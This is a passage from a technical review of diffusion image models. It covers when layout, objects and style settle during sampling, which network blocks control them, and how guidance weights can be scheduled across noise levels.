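Sammani and colleagues recommend the range from 50% to 70% and describe it as better than both rivals on every score, but this is true only of the switch at 50%. At 60% and 70% the edits are stronger, though NTI+P2P preserves slightly more of the original. Changing the prompt once is still competitive with more elaborate editors if the change comes at the right step.

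### Scoring the clean estimate

The approach that takes the least compute is to monitor an ordinary run. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) decodes the clean estimate at every step into a picture and uses CLIP to score how well it matches the prompt. The average score climbs steeply and then levels off. *CAST* fits a smooth curve to these scores and takes its point of maximum curvature, the knee, as the moment when the main layout is in place. The knee comes after 11% of sampling for SD3.5-Large, 21% for FLUX.2-dev and 14% for Qwen-Image-2512.

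These figures show when the broad content of the prompt becomes visible. They do not show that the content could no longer have changed by then, since nobody tried to change it. The exact percentages should also be read with some caution. The knee is the point of maximum curvature, which moves when either axis of the graph is stretched, so it would fall elsewhere if the horizontal axis showed noise level. CLIP also gives one score for the whole prompt, so an image with the right objects in the wrong places can score well.

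Yu and Lu use the knee to choose when to add random variation during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards better outputs. Their method clearly improved how well FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512 followed complicated prompts. But the closest competing method used the same steps, so the comparison does not test whether the knee was the right place to stop.

A related measure adapts to each image. *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment* (2026) computes the squared difference between consecutive clean estimates and treats the layout as stable once that difference becomes small. It then switches from an enriched version of the prompt back to the ordinary one. The measure adds almost no computation, but the difference also depends on how much the noise drops between steps, so a threshold tuned on one noise schedule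 may fail on another.

Even for one image, a single settling time can be misleading. Nakhli, Ramachandran and Ballan (2026), in *Unlocking Diffusion Hierarchies*, add different amounts of noise to a photograph and examine which parts have similar features in Stable Diffusion. The region similar to a point on a truck's tyre includes the truck and a nearby building at high noise, but only the wheels at low noise. The grouping changes at different noise levels for different pixels, even those with similar content.

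### Where the measures disagree

Two of these experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5, and their results are far apart. Yu and Lu find that the match with the prompt levels off after 11% of sampling. Sammani and colleagues could still add a physical trait half the time after 31% of sampling, and an accessory half the time after 47%. The layout may well be fixed when the match levels off, but many details are still changeable, so a user who stopped trying to change the image at that point would stop much too soon.

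A property can also be predictable before it is visible. Yu and Lu generated 64 images for each of ten difficult prompts with FLUX.2-dev and compared the network's activations between correct and incorrect images. For spatial relations, such as one object being left of another, the difference was largest at step 3, the earliest they checked in a 50-step run. For counts, it was clearest at step 7. Both steps come before the knee at 21%, or about step 10. Ten prompts is a small sample, and a difference between averages does not show how well activations predict the outcome for a single image. Still, the result fits with work on sparse autoencoders, which recovers a rough layout from activations at the first step.

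A large enough intervention can reverse even a nearly certain outcome, so predictability does not measure how hard an outcome is to change. A prompt switch tests only one intervention, new text at the model's usual guidance weight, and others could have different deadlines. Khilar tested directly where a correction of class proportions has to act on CIFAR-10 by applying it only above or only below $\sigma = 2.4$. The effect was smaller than the experiment's own noise, so the question remains open for that model.

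The switching experiment is therefore the most useful of the three for choosing when to intervene, but it takes a lot of compute. One full curve for a 50-step model requires 5,000 finished images. Testing fewer switching points would reduce that number, and scoring clean estimates can suggest which points to test. Restarts are better suited to monitoring how likely an unwanted result has become.

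### Do flow models settle earlier?

Sammani and colleagues report that the window for adding new concepts closes earlier and more abruptly in the two flow-matching models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev, than in the other three. Transformers cannot be the whole explanation, because PixArt-alpha is also a transformer and behaves like the older models. But the comparison uses the timestep divided by 1,000, and the same timestep can correspond to different amounts of noise in different models.

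For the older models, the noise schedule gives the conversion:

$$\sigma_k=\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_k}{\bar\alpha_k}},\qquad \bar\alpha_k=\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-\beta_i)$$

Here $\beta_i$ is the variance of the noise that training adds at timestep $i$. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, $\sqrt{\beta_i}$ rises evenly from $\sqrt{0.00085}$ to $\sqrt{0.012}$ over 1,000 timesteps. The formula gives a highest noise level of 14.61, which matches the first level in Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' setup for Stable Diffusion XL.

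For a flow model, $\sigma = t/(1-t)$, but there are two ways to read the reported numbers. They may be the model's actual time $t$. However, Sammani and colleagues describe evenly spaced timesteps and also say that they kept each model's original scheduler, which for Stable Diffusion 3.5 normally includes a shift. In that case the numbers are really the share of steps remaining, and Esser and colleagues' shift of 3 triples every $\sigma$. For accessories, the conversion gives:

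| Model | 50% crossing time | Noise level | 70% crossing time | Noise level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.46 | 1.4 | 0.58 | 2.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.41 | 1.2 | 0.53 | 1.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, if the time is $t$ | 0.53 | 1.1 | 0.62 | 1.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, if it is the share of steps left | 0.53 | 3.4 | 0.62 | 4.9 |

On the first reading, accessories settle slightly later in the flow model than in the older models, and the reported difference disappears. On the second, they settle at more than twice the older models' noise level. The finding is therefore reliable for steps but not for noise. Even a clear difference in $\sigma$ would need careful interpretation, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 compresses images into 16 numbers per grid cell instead of four, and the same noise may hide less of the picture.

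The abruptness mostly disappears under either reading. Between the 70% and 50% crossings, the noise level falls by a factor of 1.5 in the two older models and 1.4 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, and this difference is well within the spread of the measurements. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* shows the same problem in theory, where a transition becomes sharper on one common time axis but stays broad on another as the dimension of the data grows.

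The same caution applies to the knees that Yu and Lu found. With a shift of 3, the knee for SD3.5-Large at 11% of sampling falls at $\sigma \approx 24$. FLUX.2-dev's knee comes almost twice as late in steps, but a shift of about 6.5 would put it at the same noise level. On Khilar's schedule, by contrast, the sampler reaches $\sigma = 2.4$ only after 60% of its steps, so the choice between vehicle and animal would appear to come late if measured in steps.

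Training can also be designed to change the timing. *Semantic Detour Flow* (2026) describes an image model that generates a code for the content alongside the pixels and settles the content first. The class is largely determined by the time sampling reaches $t \approx 0.93$, close to pure noise. A flow model may therefore settle content early because of its schedule, its compressed format or its training. Repeating the prompt-switching experiment and recording the noise level at each switch would help separate these causes.

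## Which layers carry content and which carry detail

At every denoising step, the image passes through a stack of blocks, so editing the network's internal state means choosing a block as well as a step. The choice of block strongly affects what the edit changes. In one popular U-Net, strengthening a feature in one block can rearrange the scene, while the same kind of edit a few blocks later changes only the texture of a small patch.

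### How to read and edit activations

Each attention block of a U-Net adds an update to the data passing through it. Near the middle of Stable Diffusion 1.4, this update has 1,280 numbers for each location on a coarse grid, and individual numbers rarely correspond to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates these numbers, $x$, as a sum of a few learned directions:

$$z=\text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b))\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

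The first formula turns $x$ into a longer list of feature strengths $z$, often with 5,120 entries. ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest, perhaps 10 or 20. The second formula uses the remaining features to build $\hat x$, a reconstruction of $x$, and training minimises the squared error between the two. Because so few features can be active at once, many of them learn to match something recognisable, such as a face, a plate of food or a stretch of pavement. Column $c$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $f_c$, is the concept vector for feature $c$. It is the direction that the feature adds to the activations.

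Activation steering adds a multiple of such a direction while the image is forming:

$$x'=x+\beta f_c$$

A positive $\beta$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. SAE-based safety steering uses a negative $\beta$ to suppress unwanted content. The direction can also come from other sources, such as the difference between the activations for two prompts.

*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) adds $\beta f_c$ to the activations instead of changing $z$ and decoding the result, because the SAE's reconstruction is too rough. With $k=10$, the SAE for the U-Net's bottleneck explains 56% of the variance in the activations at the first denoising step. Decoding an edited $z$ would discard the other 44%, which adding $\beta f_c$ leaves unchanged.

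Guidance changes how strongly an edit acts because the network runs twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without. If an edit shifts both runs' predictions by $\delta$, the difference between them stays the same and the guided prediction moves by only $\delta$. If only the run with the prompt receives the edit, the guided prediction moves by $w\delta$, where $w$ is the guidance weight. If the other run also receives the opposite edit, it moves by $(2w-1)\delta$. At a guidance weight of 7.5, these shifts are 1, 7.5 and 14 times $\delta$. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in Stable Diffusion XL. Adding a "tiger texture" feature to both runs produced no visible tiger texture, even at twice the strength that worked when only the run with the prompt received it. Opposite edits to the two runs worked best.

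### Layout early, style in the middle

Tinaz and colleagues recorded activations at three times, $t=1$, $t=0.5$ and $t=0$, during 50-step runs of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They recorded from the bottleneck, which works on an 8×8 grid, and from the nearest attention blocks before and after it, which work on 16×16 grids. They trained a separate SAE for each combination of block and time, using activations from 200,000 prompts.

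To name the features, the researchers generated images for 40,000 further prompts and located the objects in them with existing recognition tools. They gave a feature an object's name if the area where it was active matched the object's area closely enough, using a threshold of 0.5 for intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. They then used the named features to predict where each noun in 5,000 new prompts would appear in the finished image.

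At the first denoising step, the bottleneck's features predicted these regions with an average IoU of about 0.26, which for two regions of equal size means that each covers about 41% of the other. The predicted layout is rough, and any guess that puts large objects near the centre would achieve some overlap. Still, the clean estimate at this step shows nothing recognisable, so the activations contain information about the layout well before a person could see it. Accuracy levelled off by $t=0.5$, partly because the automatic labels were sometimes less accurate than the predictions.

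Prediction alone does not show that these features influence the picture. To test this, Tinaz and colleagues edited the bottleneck during three stages of generation: early ($t$ from 1 to 0.6), middle (0.6 to 0.2) and final (0.2 to 0). On Stable Diffusion's standard schedule, the boundaries fall at noise levels of about 2.3 and 0.57. For the first test, they tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture:

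$$x'_{ij}=\begin{cases}x_{ij}+\beta\sum_c f_c & \text{inside the chosen quarter}\\[2pt] x_{ij}-\sum_c f_c & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

The sum covers all features that carry the object's name, and $\beta$ grows with the overall strength of the features at each location. The second line only approximates switching the object off, because doing so exactly would require subtracting each vector multiplied by its current strength. For the second test, they added a single style-related vector at every location, using features for a cartoon look, beach scenes and paintings.

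| Stage | Object in the chosen quarter | Image moves towards the style | Average gain in CLIP similarity | Change to the image (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.39 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.11 |

LPIPS measures how different two images look, with 0 for identical images. Random placement would put the object in the right quarter 25% of the time, so the early edit clearly worked and the final one did nothing useful. In the middle stage, the placement edit mostly produced distortions. In one image, it turned a tea cup into a book instead of moving the large book already in the scene.

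Style followed a different pattern. Early style edits rearranged the composition without producing the style, and changing their strength did not help. Middle-stage edits added a cartoon look or sandy texture while keeping objects in place, and final-stage edits altered only minor texture. The percentages overstate the evidence for style because any increase in CLIP similarity counted as success, so an edit with no systematic effect might pass about half the time. In the middle stage, average similarity rose from 0.199 to 0.220, which is about three times the gain in the other stages but still small.

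The strength of the edits also varied. For placement, $\beta$ was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end. These numbers are not directly comparable because each stage had its own SAE with its own scale, but the test did not use the same strength at every stage. If the concept vectors have length one, as is usual, a strength of 4,000 would make the edit much larger than the block's own contribution.

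Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the early edit had to be this strong because information bypassed it, both through the skip connections around the edited bottleneck and through the run without the prompt. The skip connections probably matter even more in the middle stage, when the half-finished image already shows the object and they can carry its position past the edit. The failure at that stage shows only that a bottleneck edit could no longer move the object. An edit in another block might still have worked.

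The result for style seems to conflict with the prompt-switching experiments of Sammani and colleagues, in which style was among the first properties to settle. But a late prompt switch changes only the text that the network receives, while steering adds the style directly at every location. The two tests also require different amounts of change, since giving a finished composition a cartoon surface is easier than redrawing a photograph with a cartoon's shapes.

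The early intervention may have failed because the SAE had no clean "cartoon" feature to strengthen at high noise. The researchers picked the early style features by comparing the names of the objects linked to them with those of the middle-stage features, and these names are a poor guide to style. Early concepts also overlap more: the average similarity between two different concepts was 0.43 at the first step, 0.36 in the middle and 0.34 at the end.

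### What the blocks of a U-Net do

Tinaz and colleagues edited the bottleneck because Kwon, Jeong and Uh had earlier found interpretable editing directions there. In a larger U-Net, it turned out to be one of the less effective places. Surkov and colleagues studied SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that generates in one to four steps. They removed the updates of its 11 cross-attention blocks one at a time and looked at what changed in the pictures. Four blocks near the middle had the largest effects:

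| Block | Position | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Just before the bottleneck | Changes composition, including object sizes, orientation and framing |
| mid.0 | Bottleneck | Subtle and hard to describe |
| up.0.0 | Just after the bottleneck | Removes local details, mostly keeps the composition |
| up.0.1 | One block later | Removes most colour and texture |

All four blocks work on 16×16 grids, so resolution cannot explain why one affects composition and another affects style. Their order in the network is a better guide, because composition comes before detail and colour within a single pass, much as it does across denoising steps.

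The researchers then trained SAEs on these blocks and measured how far the effects of an edit spread. They strengthened or weakened a feature in proportion to its original activity and compared how much pixels changed inside and outside the area where it was active. When they weakened features strongly, the average change for up.0.1 was 125 inside and 27 outside, out of a maximum of 765. For down.2.1, it was 148 inside and 116 outside. A composition edit therefore affects most of the picture even if its feature is active in only one part.

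In another experiment, the researchers transferred features between images. They generated each pair of images from the same starting noise, using prompts that differed in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny. They then took the features that were much stronger in the pig's area than in the bunny's and added them while the bunny image was forming. Most of these features came from up.0.1 when the change was to colour, material, background or style, and from up.0.0 when it was to objects, content or pose.

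Few of the selected features came from down.2.1, despite its strong effect in the other tests. This may be because paired images often share their layout and so differ little in composition features. Counting selected features measures where two runs differ, which is only indirect evidence of what each block controls.

For a given amount of change to the original image, transferring SAE features brought it closer to the new prompt than editing individual neurons or steering with the whole difference in activations. The exception was deleting an object, where a common failure was the object moving elsewhere. Steering with the whole difference still did well, and SAE edits approached its results as they transferred more features. SAEs give finer control over what to transfer.

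*MARBLE* (2025), a method for changing the materials of objects in photographs, supports the idea of a specialised style block. *MARBLE* injects information about a material into one U-Net block at a time and finds that a single block near the bottleneck handles both material and style. Injecting into only that block helps preserve the object's shape and lighting. But because the block handles both material and style, choosing a block cannot separate a change in one from a change in the other.

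### Readable in many blocks, editable in few

Tinaz and colleagues report that no block specialised strongly in composition. They could predict the layout from all three blocks they studied, most accurately from the block after the bottleneck and least accurately from the bottleneck itself, whose grid is coarser. This doesn't necessarily contradict the clear roles in SDXL Turbo, because Tinaz and colleagues compared blocks by reading their activations, while Surkov and colleagues removed or edited them.

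A block can contain readable information without having much control over the result. Once one block has shaped the layout, later blocks receive it as input, and their activations reflect it. In SDXL Turbo's bottleneck, for example, images that strongly activated the same feature had an average CLIP similarity of 0.70, compared with 0.57 for random images. The bottleneck's features were therefore fairly specific, but editing them barely changed the picture.

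The removal and editing tests deserve more weight when choosing where to steer. The two models also differ, so SDXL Turbo's weak bottleneck does not prove that Stable Diffusion 1.4 has one. Running the placement test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in all three blocks at all three stages would show whether its bottleneck is weak and whether objects become impossible to move by the middle of generation.

*Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024) added noise to real photographs, passed them through Stable Diffusion 1.5 with an empty prompt and tested how well a small classifier could recognise the subject from the activations. For breeds of cats and dogs, a layer in the second up block gave 89% accuracy and the bottleneck 70%. For broad categories such as ships and elephants, the bottleneck's SAE features matched the classes best. Activations in the next up block corresponded more to textures such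 as grass. Coarse categories are easiest to read in the middle of the network, and fine distinctions somewhat later. The same caution applies here, because no experiment in *Revelio* changed a generated image.

### Locating content in diffusion transformers

Researchers have tested the 57 blocks of FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer, in several ways. The first 19 are double-stream blocks, which keep text and image in separate streams (*SHIFT*, 2026). The other 38 are single-stream blocks, which join text and image into one sequence and process both with the same weights.

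Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SplitFlux*, tested these blocks by swapping the prompt. They ran the model with two prompts and saved the text representation at every block. In a third run, they used the second prompt's representation in a chosen range of blocks and the first prompt's elsewhere. The two prompts differed in the object for one set of 100 images and in the object's colour for another set of 100.

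| Blocks receiving the second prompt | New object appears | New colour appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 0% | 0% |
| 20–57 | 100% | 100% |
| 20–29 | 100% | 0% |
| 30–57 | 0% | 95% |

The result for blocks 20–29 is striking because the original object did not reappear, even though the 28 blocks after them still received its name. Yang and colleagues conclude that the earlier single-stream blocks control content and the later ones control style. But their style prompts contained only colours, so the table gives no evidence about brushwork or other aspects of style.

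The boundary is also less sharp than the percentages suggest. Small add-on weights trained to reproduce a particular subject preserved its identity better when extended to blocks 30–32, but they also brought in more of the original picture's style.

A block where swapping the prompt has no effect may still be a good place to edit the image's activations. The swap shows only that the text input to the first 19 blocks does not determine the result when all later blocks receive the original prompt. When Surkov and colleagues removed, replaced or steered activations in a fast version of FLUX.1, layer 18, one of the last double-stream blocks, consistently had a large effect. *SHIFT* also steers FLUX.1 mainly in the double-stream blocks. Neither finding shows that editing one early block is enough, since Surkov and colleagues got their high-quality results by adding a feature to every layer from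 18 onwards.

The prompt reaches the image by a second route. FLUX.1 condenses the whole prompt into one vector, combines it with the timestep and uses the result to adjust the computation inside its blocks. Swapping the word-by-word text leaves this route unchanged, so the swap may miss part of the prompt's influence.

#### Finding the blocks for a particular concept

A more flexible method looks for the blocks where particular words add most to the image. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, score the contribution of word $j$ to image location $i$ as

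$$\text{cont}_{i,j}=\Big\|\sum_h a^h_{i,j}\,v^h_j\,W^h_o\Big\|$$

Attention runs in several parallel copies called heads, numbered by $h$. Here $a$ is the attention weight the location gives to the word, $v$ is the word's value, and $W_o$ converts the result back into the image's representation. The score measures how much the word adds to that representation, which can be small even when the attention weight is large. The blocks are then ranked by their average score over locations, prompts and random seeds.

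A test of the ranking replaces the prompt in the top-ranked blocks with a neutral version. For "the Batman walking through a desert", those blocks receive "a character walking through a desert", while the rest keep the original. If Batman disappears from the image, those blocks were important for producing him. The test covers artists' styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and unsafe content such as nudity.

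The important blocks differed considerably between models and concepts. SANA, a relatively small and fast transformer, concentrated most knowledge in a narrow set of blocks, while PixArt-alpha spread it more widely. In PixArt-alpha, feeding neutral text to 4 of the 28 blocks was enough to remove the recognisable style of about 80% of artists, but Picasso's style typically required 6 to 8 blocks and Van Gogh's about 12. In FLUX, the method removed copyrighted characters, places and celebrities much more easily than animals. A list of important blocks for one model or concept therefore needs retesting before it is used for another.

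Zarei and colleagues also compared their ranking with a search through every set of six consecutive blocks in PixArt-alpha. Changing the best set lowered a style-similarity score by 0.081. Changing the six blocks with the largest attention contributions lowered it by 0.070, which is 86% of the effect, and finding them took about one twenty-eighth of the computation. The ranking is a good shortcut, but it does not always find the best blocks to change.

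Yang and colleagues changed objects with 100% success through ten blocks of the same model, but their task differed from the one that proved difficult with animals. They supplied the name of a competing object, while a neutral phrase such as "an animal" still permits the original one. Removing a concept was also usually harder than inserting one when prompts were switched over time. A block that is sufficient for adding a concept may therefore not be sufficient for removing it.

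*Stable Flow*, by Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues, looks for "vital layers", transformer layers that Zarei and colleagues describe as particularly effective for image editing. Timing still matters when such layers are chosen. In a comparison by Sammani and colleagues, a single well-timed prompt switch preserved as much of the original image as *Stable Flow* and moved it much further in the intended direction. However, the two methods differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to timing alone.

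Knowing which blocks to retrain can also reduce the time and memory needed to change a model permanently. To make PixArt-alpha forget an artist's style, Zarei and colleagues retrained only 5 of its 28 blocks. This removed the style about as well as retraining the whole model and did less damage to related concepts. It was also 15–20% faster and used roughly 30% less memory.

### Varying layer and time together

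Most of these experiments change the layer and apply the edit at every step, or change the time and keep the layer fixed. If layout depends on certain layers only at high noise, both kinds will miss part of the pattern. *An Image is Worth Multiple Words* (Agarwal, Karanam and colleagues, 2023) varied both layer and time by giving Stable Diffusion different prompts in different layers and stages of the same run.

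They divided its 16 cross-attention layers into coarse ones on grids of 8×8 and 16×16, moderate ones mostly on 32×32, and fine ones on 64×64. They also divided the run into four stages. In one example, the coarse layers received "standing" in the first stage and "sitting" afterwards, while the moderate layers received "red" early and "white" later. The result was a red, standing cat. From such examples, they concluded that each property depends on a particular combination:

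| Property | Layers that matter | Time that matters | Approximate noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Coarse | 1 to 0.8 | 14.6 to 5.1 |
| Object | Coarse | 0.8 to 0.2 | 5.1 to 0.57 |
| Colour | Moderate | 1 to 0.6 | 14.6 to 2.3 |
| Style | Moderate | 1 to 0.6 | 14.6 to 2.3 |

Intervening in the fine layers or during the last fifth of the run had no visible effect on layout, object, colour or style. Timing can separate layout from object, because they depend on the same layers at different times. The choice of layer can separate layout from colour, which overlap in time but use different layers. Neither method separates colour from style, because they share both layers and timing.

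The table is based on a few example images, but Agarwal and colleagues also used it to build a method, MATTE, whose scores provide some indirect support. MATTE learns separate stand-in words for the colour, style, object and layout of a reference picture, and each word affects only its own layers and stages. They compared MATTE with P+, which separates properties by layer alone, and ProSpect, which separates them by time alone. Each test took one property from the reference picture and another from the prompt, then used CLIP to measure how well the result matched both.

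MATTE's largest gains over P+ were for the pairs that share layers, colour with style (0.06) and layout with object (0.05). Its largest gains over ProSpect were for pairs that overlap in time, colour with style and layout with colour (0.07 each). Both results are as expected from the table. However, part of the gain comes from extra terms in MATTE's training that push colour away from style and tie the object word to the object's class. Without these terms, its similarity score fell from 0.71 to 0.62 for colour and from 0.72 to 0.65 for objects.

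Agarwal and colleagues' timing for style again differs from that of Tinaz and colleagues, whose style edits worked best between $t=0.6$ and $t=0.2$. Agarwal and colleagues changed only the prompt, and their result agrees with the early deadline for style in prompt switching. The disagreement is therefore mainly between two kinds of intervention. A style has to be in the prompt early, while steering can still add some of its surface features later. The two studies are consistent on objects, since Agarwal and colleagues find that an object's identity can still change after its position has settled, as with the tea cup that became a book.

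Surkov and colleagues also varied both layer and time in the full Stable Diffusion XL model, switching on individual features during successive five-step windows of a 25-step run. Features from up.0.1, the colour and texture block, started working later than those from down.2.1, the composition block. These results are examples without success rates, but they come from direct edits in more than one block.

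*Revelio* gives numbers for a small grid of layers and times, though only for reading activations. The table shows how often the classifier identified the correct pet breed:

| Model and layer | $t=0.025$ | $t=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, bottleneck | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, second up block | 88.6% | 86.9% |
| Diffusion transformer, block 10 | 87.5% | 80.9% |
| Diffusion transformer, block 14 | 88.6% | 83.0% |

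In the U-Net, changing the layer made a difference of about 19 percentage points, and changing the time made a difference of about 2. In the transformer, the differences were 1 to 2 points for layer and 6 to 7 for time. The two transformer blocks tested are close together in the stack, so comparing blocks farther apart might show a larger effect of depth. Both times tested are late in generation, so Kim and colleagues' figures don't show how layer and time interact while the layout is forming.

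For newer transformers, *DifFRACT* (2026) follows features across both blocks and steps. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, in the first 16 blocks of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and of two versions of FLUX.1. It compares four steps in each model. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium these are steps 0, 20, 29 and 35 of 40, or $t$ of about 1, 0.75, 0.53 and 0.30 if the model uses its usual shift of 3. In FLUX.1, the first 16 blocks are all double-stream, so the analysis leaves out the single-stream blocks where swapping the prompt changed objects and colours.

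Some developers already combine layer and timing. In *Realiz3D*, Sobol, Sohn and colleagues (2026) train a diffusion transformer on computer renderings and on realistic images that the model generated before this training. A switch in the model's blocks selects either look. The renderings teach the model to follow a given 3D shape, but they also make its pictures look artificial. During generation, they set selected early blocks and early steps to the rendering mode, so that the image follows the shape more closely, and leave later blocks and steps in the realistic mode. They tune this combination once and use it for every image. Because the setting changes blocks and steps together, its success would not be enough to determine how much each contributes.

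## Changing the prompt's influence during generation

Classifier-free guidance (CFG) is easier to schedule than an edit inside the network because the sampler combines the predictions made with and without the prompt at every denoising step and can use a different weight each time.

### Why the weight need not be constant

Nothing in training favours a constant weight, because the weight appears only during sampling. Theory does not favour one either. At any single noise level, guidance with weight $w$ points towards the distribution

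$$p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^{w}$$

which multiplies the probability of each image $x$ by a power of how well it matches the prompt $y$. It would be natural to expect the finished images to follow this formula too, but Chen, Xu and Bu (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization*, show that in general they do not. Applying the formula to clean images and then adding noise gives a different result from adding noise first. In their example with two clusters, a constant weight of 5 squeezed the samples much more tightly than the formula would, and pushed some of them into places where the original data has almost nothing.

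### Guidance at middle noise levels

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested the simplest alternative, which switches guidance on for only part of the run:

$$w(\sigma)=\begin{cases}w & \text{if } \sigma_{\text{lo}}<\sigma\le\sigma_{\text{hi}}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With a guidance weight of 1 outside the guidance interval, the model still follows the prompt but no longer exaggerates its effect. Each step outside the interval then needs one run of the network instead of two.

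A one-dimensional example shows how guidance can harm samples at high noise. The numbers that match the prompt form two separate peaks, and exact formulas replace the trained network. With $w = 6$ at every noise level, almost all samples end in one peak. Guidance pushes each sample away from where it would go without the prompt, and at high noise this carries samples far outside the range they should occupy. Switching guidance off at high noise restores both peaks, while switching it off at low noise changes little. Exact predictions already give the right distribution without guidance, so the example can show only the harm, and the benefit has to be measured on real models.

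The main measure was FID. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a list of features, and the score combines the means $m$ and covariance matrices $C$ of these features for real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images:

$$\text{FID}=\|m_r-m_g\|^2+\text{Tr}\!\left(C_r+C_g-2(C_rC_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Excellent but very similar images have too small a standard deviation, so FID penalises lost variety as well as poor quality.

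On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes, limiting guidance to an interval lowered FID for all three models tested at 512×512 pixels:

| Model | FID, constant weight | FID, interval | Guided noise levels | Best constant weight | Best weight in interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM2-S | 2.23 | 1.68 | 0.28 to 2.90 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| EDM2-XXL | 1.81 | 1.40 | 0.19 to 1.61 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
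| DiT-XL/2 | 3.04 | 2.40 | 0.34 to 1.02 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

For EDM2-XXL, the best interval covers only 6 of the 32 steps, the 18th to the 23rd. When the score is computed with a different network, DINOv2, the best interval for the same model is at higher noise levels, from 0.60 to 5.00, so the choice of interval depends partly on how one scores the images. The gain on this second score came mainly from recall, the share of real images that resemble something the model generates. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, hardly changed.

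The upper end of the guidance interval matters much more than the lower end. Extending guidance to higher noise worsened FID, while extending it to lower noise brought no benefit and required extra computation. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore suggest tuning the upper end first, with the lower end at zero. Fading the guidance weight in and out worked no better than switching it on and off. Tests that turned guidance on or off at one step at a time consistently underestimated the harm, which suggests that the harm builds up over consecutive steps.

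For Stable Diffusion XL, they chose a wider guidance interval by eye, from $\sigma = 5.42$ down to 0.28, with a weight of 16. This interval covers half the steps and makes generation over 20% faster. Guidance at higher noise levels simplified the layout and oversaturated the colours, while starting it too late left pictures cluttered and their colours bland.

### Guidance near pure noise

An experiment in *Semantic Detour Flow* seems to show the opposite. It generated one image for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, always from the same starting noise, and applied guidance with a weight of 3 during different parts of the run. A separate classifier checked whether each image showed the right class.

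| Time range with guidance | Images of the right class | Unguided errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3% | |
| 1 to 0.95 | 75.6% | 60% |
| 0.95 to 0.9 | 60.8% | 33% |
| 0.9 to 0 | 59.6% | 32% |
| 1 to 0 | 85.3% | 76% |

Guidance in the first 5% of the time range corrected almost twice as many errors as guidance throughout the last 90%, but the 100-step schedule that the paper recommends puts almost half of its steps in that first 5%.

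Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Class accuracy can be high when every castle is recognisable, even if they all look alike, but FID gets worse when images lack variety. The models also differ. *Semantic Detour Flow* is designed to settle the class unusually early, so an ordinary model may need guidance over a different range.

Early guidance worsened FID in a larger version of the same model. With guidance starting at $t = 0.95$, FID on 10,000 images was 4.02. Starting at pure noise raised it to 7.23, which is worse than the 6.34 with no guidance. Guidance also made images of the same class more alike, lowering the average distance between their features from 0.466 to 0.403. In this model, guidance does the most damage to the overall set of images at the same steps where it gives the most control over the class.

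### Why early guidance costs variety

The two-cluster example from earlier, with clusters at $\pm\mu$, explains both effects. If the prompt asks for the right-hand cluster, the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt is

$$D_{\text{with}}-D_{\text{without}}=\frac{2\mu\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\,P(\text{left}\mid x)$$

where the last factor is the probability that the noisy point $x$ came from the left-hand cluster. With $\mu = 20$ and $x = 20$, the difference is 15 at $\sigma = 40$, 4.8 at $\sigma = 20$ and only 0.014 at $\sigma = 10$. Once the noisy point itself makes the answer clear, the prompt adds almost nothing, and guidance has nothing to amplify. *Semantic Detour Flow* includes a similar bound for images. In its trained model, the size of the guidance term fell from 0.27 near pure noise to 0.043 at $t = 0.9$.

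Variety falls because guidance moves some points further than others. At $\sigma = 40$, the difference is 25 for a point at −20 but 15 for a point at 20, so guidance moves the first point further and brings the two closer together. Guidance also shifts the finished samples. After it stops, later steps shrink any displacement roughly in proportion to the noise, so moving a point by 20 at $\sigma = 40$ moves the final number by about 0.5, half the cluster's standard deviation.

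Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, worked out the same effects for data with many dimensions. Guidance acts almost entirely before the class is settled, pushes the average too far from the other class and narrows the spread. Both errors shrink as the number of dimensions grows. In simulations they were clear with 2 dimensions and practically absent with 200. These calculations and the example of the lost peak assume perfect predictions, so early guidance can do harm even without errors in the network, though such errors may make it worse.

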